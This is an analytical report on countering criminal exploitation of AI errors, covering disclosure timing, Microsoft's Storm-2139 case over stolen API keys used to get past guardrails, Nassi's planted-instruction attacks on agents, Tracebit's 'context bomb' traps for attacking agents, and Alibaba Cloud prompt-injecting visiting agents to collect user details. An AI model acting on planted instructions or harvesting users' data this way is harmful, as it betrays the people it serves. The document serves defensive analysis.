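Nobody seems to publish fix times for AI errors, so the best evidence comes from ordinary software. *SoK* (2026), a review of how AI has changed the search for software flaws, found no noticeable change in the time from report to fix. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws and passes them to software makers, allows 120 days for a fix, and makers have mostly met that deadline. But most of the flaws that researchers reported in bulk remain unfixed. AI tools that find thousands of errors could cause the same backlog for AI developers.

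A 120-day deadline would be far too long for a hosted model. If the twenty buyers kept finding new victims for that long, they would make $940,000. The developer doesn't have to wait for customers to install an update, but does have to check that a change hasn't made the model worse at something else. A temporary filter will therefore often be quicker than retraining.

Even hosted products can stay vulnerable for weeks. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes a flaw that let attackers steal users' data through the chatbot Grok. A researcher told the company behind Grok in June, and the chatbot was still leaking data in August. This is one case, and probably an unusually bad one, since journalists are more likely to write about unfixed flaws.

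### Does publishing an error help attackers or defenders?

According to Hughes and colleagues, new kinds of attack rarely come from the criminal underground, which has little money for research. Academics, security companies and governments develop most of them, and criminals adapt the results. On this view, publishing a detailed paper is a concern because it gives criminals research they couldn't easily do themselves.

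So far, however, criminals have been slow to use such research. Google saw few advanced methods from published research in the instructions planted on web pages, and the accidental release of Churilov's list of invented package names caused no visible rush to register the names. *SoK* also found that the time between a software flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack had not noticeably shortened. Criminals may become faster as agents do more of the work of turning a paper into an attack.

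Whether to publish an error also depends on who has to fix it. Suppose publication brings ten times as many attackers, and losses rise in proportion to both the number of attackers and the number of vulnerable companies. Nine in ten of those companies would have to fix the error just to bring losses back to where they started. With a hosted model, the developer can fix the error for everyone before publication, so publishing does little harm and lets other developers check their own models.

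With an open-weight model, each company has to act for itself, and it can't until it hears about the error. Researchers can help by first publishing the conditions under which the model fails and a way to block the failure, while holding back the working attack. Some criminals will work out the attack themselves, but the skill required will limit their number for a time.

### Using different models side by side

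A company can use two models to check the same decision. Suppose an insurer's model approves 10 of every 100 false claims. If a second model made unrelated mistakes at the same rate, and the insurer paid only when both approved, 1 false claim in 100 would get through. But if the second model also approves half of the false claims that the first approves, 5 will get through. Either way, the insurer would reject more honest claims. If each model wrongly rejects 5 per cent of them, requiring both to approve could raise the share rejected to nearly 10 per cent.

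The protection is therefore weakest against errors that models share, which are the ones criminals gain most from exploiting. In Nassi's attacks, for example, one kind of planted instruction succeeded in 43 to 83 per cent of trials on nine commercial agents, most of them from different companies, while a plain instruction succeeded in at most 3 per cent. Nassi ran only 30 trials on each agent, but the gap is far too large to be chance. A company that replaced one of these agents with another would gain little protection from this kind of attack.

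Pairing a model with a completely different kind of check is usually better than pairing it with a second model. For example, a spending limit in ordinary software works the same way whatever text an agent has read. Variety among models is still useful across an industry, because a criminal who finds an error in one insurer's system can't assume that the next insurer's system will make the same error.

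### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

The best-documented attempt to cut off criminals' access to AI is Microsoft's lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* describes three layers in the group. Creators wrote software to get round the guardrails of AI services. Providers adapted it and sold access at different prices. Users made forbidden images, including non-consensual sexual images of celebrities. This resembles the forecast division of work between packagers, suppliers and operators, except that the money came from users rather than victims.

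The service they abused already had fairly strict controls. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes how customers had to qualify for access and give their real name and location. Filters checked requests and results, and other software looked for repeated abuse. The group got in with API keys that legitimate customers had left exposed, so stricter checks on new customers would not have kept it out. Limiting the spending on each key, or the computers that can use it, would have been more useful, though it would have inconvenienced customers somewhat.

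Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia court in December 2024, and the court allowed it to seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It argued that an American court could hear the case partly because the scheme depended on American companies, including Amazon's cloud service, Cloudflare and the registries that run .org and .net. A court can also use this dependence to disrupt a group whose members live beyond its reach.

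In response, some members of the group published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and suspected members emailed the lawyers to blame one another. The sender of one email claimed that a single reseller had over 3,500 users. Microsoft presents this reaction as proof of a powerful deterrent.

It is better evidence of alarm than of a lasting effect. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* states that the seizure cut off the group's income, but gives no figures for stolen-key use before and after it. The complaint alleges that some of the defendants had access to other companies' AI services, which Microsoft could not protect. Criminals were still running hacking tools on stolen keys in 2026. The case probably damaged one group but had little effect on the wider trade.

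Microsoft gives a more useful measure for its earlier case against Storm-1152, a Vietnamese group that had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts. After Microsoft seized the group's infrastructure, fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60 per cent. This figure covers all fraudulent sign-ups, not just one seller's websites, but Microsoft doesn't report how long the fall lasted.

Courts have also begun to ban criminals from using AI products. Law360's *Google Gets Judge To Block 'Outsider Enterprise' Phishing* reports that a New York judge barred an alleged Chinese fraud group from using Gemini and other AI tools for text message scams. People who run such scams are unlikely to obey the ban, so it will matter only if AI companies can recognise their accounts.

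Closing accounts has a more basic limit. A criminal needs an account to run a jailbroken chatbot, but one who plants text on a web page to attack other people's agents may need an account only for practice.

### Names, badges and add-ons

A few names account for a large share of the invented packages that models suggest, so package registries could solve part of their problem by reserving those that are still available. Few legitimate programmers would notice. The registries would have to repeat this when new models came out, but Churilov's low estimate of the cost of a sweep suggests that they could afford to.

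Stores for agent add-ons face a harder problem, because they have to judge what an add-on does and who made it. They could give a "verified" badge to makers who prove their identity, but criminals already sell something similar for ordinary software, the digital certificates that identify who published a program. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a service that had helped criminals disguise malware as legitimate software since May 2025.

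The sellers used forged identity documents and shell companies to pass the checks, according to internetcases' summary of the court's ruling. Microsoft cancelled more than 200 of their certificates in October 2025, but they continued. In May 2026, Microsoft went to court to seize their domain.

A badge can even help a criminal who obtains one, since users trust it. It also adds little to the cost of each attempt, because one badge can cover attacks on thousands of victims. Stores would make badges less valuable to criminals by restricting what every new add-on can do until it has been in use for some time. Legitimate makers would have to wait too, which would frustrate some of them.

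### Limits on what agents can spend

In the worked example, each successful attempt earns the criminal $200. If an agent could spend no more than $40 without its owner's approval, attempts would bring in at most one cent on average, which is what each attempt costs. The limit would have to apply to total spending over a period, because otherwise the criminal could take five payments of $40.

Owners would have to approve more purchases, and people who see too many such requests tend to approve them without reading. Agents could ask only before paying someone for the first time, which would let regular shopping continue as usual while most thefts would still trigger a question. The companies that make agents can introduce these limits themselves, but a shopping agent that keeps asking for permission is less attractive to customers. Companies would have a stronger reason to introduce the limits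 if they had to share the cost of refunds.

Limits on payments don't stop an agent from giving away passwords or private files. To prevent that, defenders have to restrict what the agent can read and where it can send information.

Cash-out is the broadest of the five points. A bank can stop a suspicious transfer without knowing anything about AI, because it doesn't matter whether the thief fooled a person or an agent. This breadth is also a weakness against the exploitation of AI errors in particular, because criminals who exploit them can use the same mules and careless exchanges as everyone else, and those services will survive as long as other frauds pay for them.

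### Using the errors in criminals' own AI

The AI agents that criminals use in attacks also make predictable errors. The security company Tracebit has tested a way to exploit these errors that it calls a context bomb. In its first version, the defender places a short text beside decoy passwords that no legitimate user should open. The text concerns something the attacker's model is trained to refuse, so the model's guardrails stop the attack.

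Tracebit tested this on five leading models in 152 simulated attacks. The share of attacks that gained full administrator control fell from 57 to 5 per cent, and the share that achieved any goal fell from 91 to 15 per cent. But Schneier (2026) points out in *Prompt Injections for Defense* that the method works only on agents with guardrails, and expects more attackers to run models without them.

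Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*, published in October 2026, describes tests of nine techniques that mostly try to mislead an agent or waste its time. In the tests, seven models, including models from the Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek families, carried out simulated attacks on an Amazon cloud network. A fake security report that described real targets as decoys led some agents to leave those targets alone. Another technique sent agents to a service with endless pages, where GLM, a Chinese model, worked through 825 pages that contained the same six fragments.

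Townsend (2026), in *'Context Bombs' Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, reports that nine techniques cut attack success by up to 91 per cent and made a successful attack 23 times as expensive. With all nine in place, OpenAI's Astra took nearly nine times as long and achieved less than half as much. If costs rose 23-fold, a criminal who succeeded in 1 break-in out of 100 would break even only if each victim lost about $770,000, up from the earlier figure of $33,600. That would put most small companies out of danger.

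These results probably overstate how well the method works. Tracebit sells it, and the attacks had a two-hour limit, so an agent that only needed more time could count as a failure. One technique may have backfired, since Astra reached its goals sooner when it had read the fake report. Criminals will also learn to recognise the traps, so defenders will have to keep replacing them, just as sellers of jailbreaks have to replace their products. Still, a trap that only delays an agent gives defenders time to respond to the alarm.

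### Alibaba Cloud's prompts to visiting agents

A company that plants instructions for AI agents may affect its own customers. In late 2026, a developer noticed that Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud company, was answering AI agents' ordinary requests with instructions for the agents. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the text asked for the user's login name, email and internet addresses, and the agent's task and operating instructions.

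Alibaba Cloud described this as a defence against suspected automated abuse, triggered by an unusually high number of requests, but the developer found that a single request could trigger it. The company has promised to stop sending such prompts and to use countermeasures only when it has conclusive evidence of misuse. Nobody has shown that any agent handed over the information.

The Alibaba Cloud case is a serious objection to careless deception, but less so to Tracebit's method. Alibaba Cloud sent its text to paying customers who had done nothing unusual except use an agent, and tried to collect private information from them. Legitimate users, by contrast, have no reason to open a decoy password inside a private network, and a trap that stops an agent takes nothing from the agent's owner. A company's own maintenance agents could still set off the trap by accident, so the company needs to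 tell them where the decoys are.

Traps on public pages are harder to justify. Google found a website that tried to lure AI agents to a page that never finishes loading. The site's owner can't tell a criminal's agent from one reading the page for a blind user. If many respectable companies planted such instructions, defenders would also find it harder to pick out the ones planted by criminals.

### When there is no developer to act

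Open-weight models seem to make many of these measures ineffective, because their developers cannot control downloaded copies. If criminals can simply switch to open models, fixes, bounties and account checks may only inconvenience everyone else.

How far this objection holds depends on who runs the model that makes the error. It is largely right when an open model fails to refuse a criminal's request, because the criminal runs the model and has no reason to install a repair. But when an insurer's open model approves a false claim, the insurer is the victim, so it wants to fix the error. It can do so without the developer's help, for instance by having a person review large claims.

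| Measure | Error in the criminal's open model | Error in the victim's open model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's fix | Criminals ignore it | Works once the victim installs it |
| Account closures | No account to close | Little use |
| Registry and store controls | Limit what criminals can publish | Block some harmful code |
| Spending limits | Help if the target is an agent | Work |
| Cash-out controls | Work if the crime brings in money | Work |
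| Deception | Works if it doesn't need guardrails | Works if the attacker uses an agent |

Criminals also lose some capability when they switch to open models, which have trailed the best closed ones by several months on hacking tasks. Hughes and colleagues found that criminals mostly adopted mainstream AI products rather than specialized criminal ones, and that guardrails had a real effect. This suggests that open models were not yet an easy substitute. Guardrails will matter less as open models improve, since a criminal only needs a model that is good enough for the job.

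For errors in victims' models, the main danger is delay. Many companies won't know that the model they downloaded has a flaw, and the developer may not know who downloaded it. The websites that distribute open models are well placed to warn these companies, and one of the largest, Hugging Face, worked with Longpre and colleagues on their reporting system. Each company must still act on the warning, so some will remain vulnerable for months.

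The objection is strongest for crimes that don't require fooling an agent or laundering money. Someone who makes sexual images of a real person with an open model on a home computer has no account to close and no payment to block. Storm-2139's customers could move to such a model, and no intervention at the five points would stop them.
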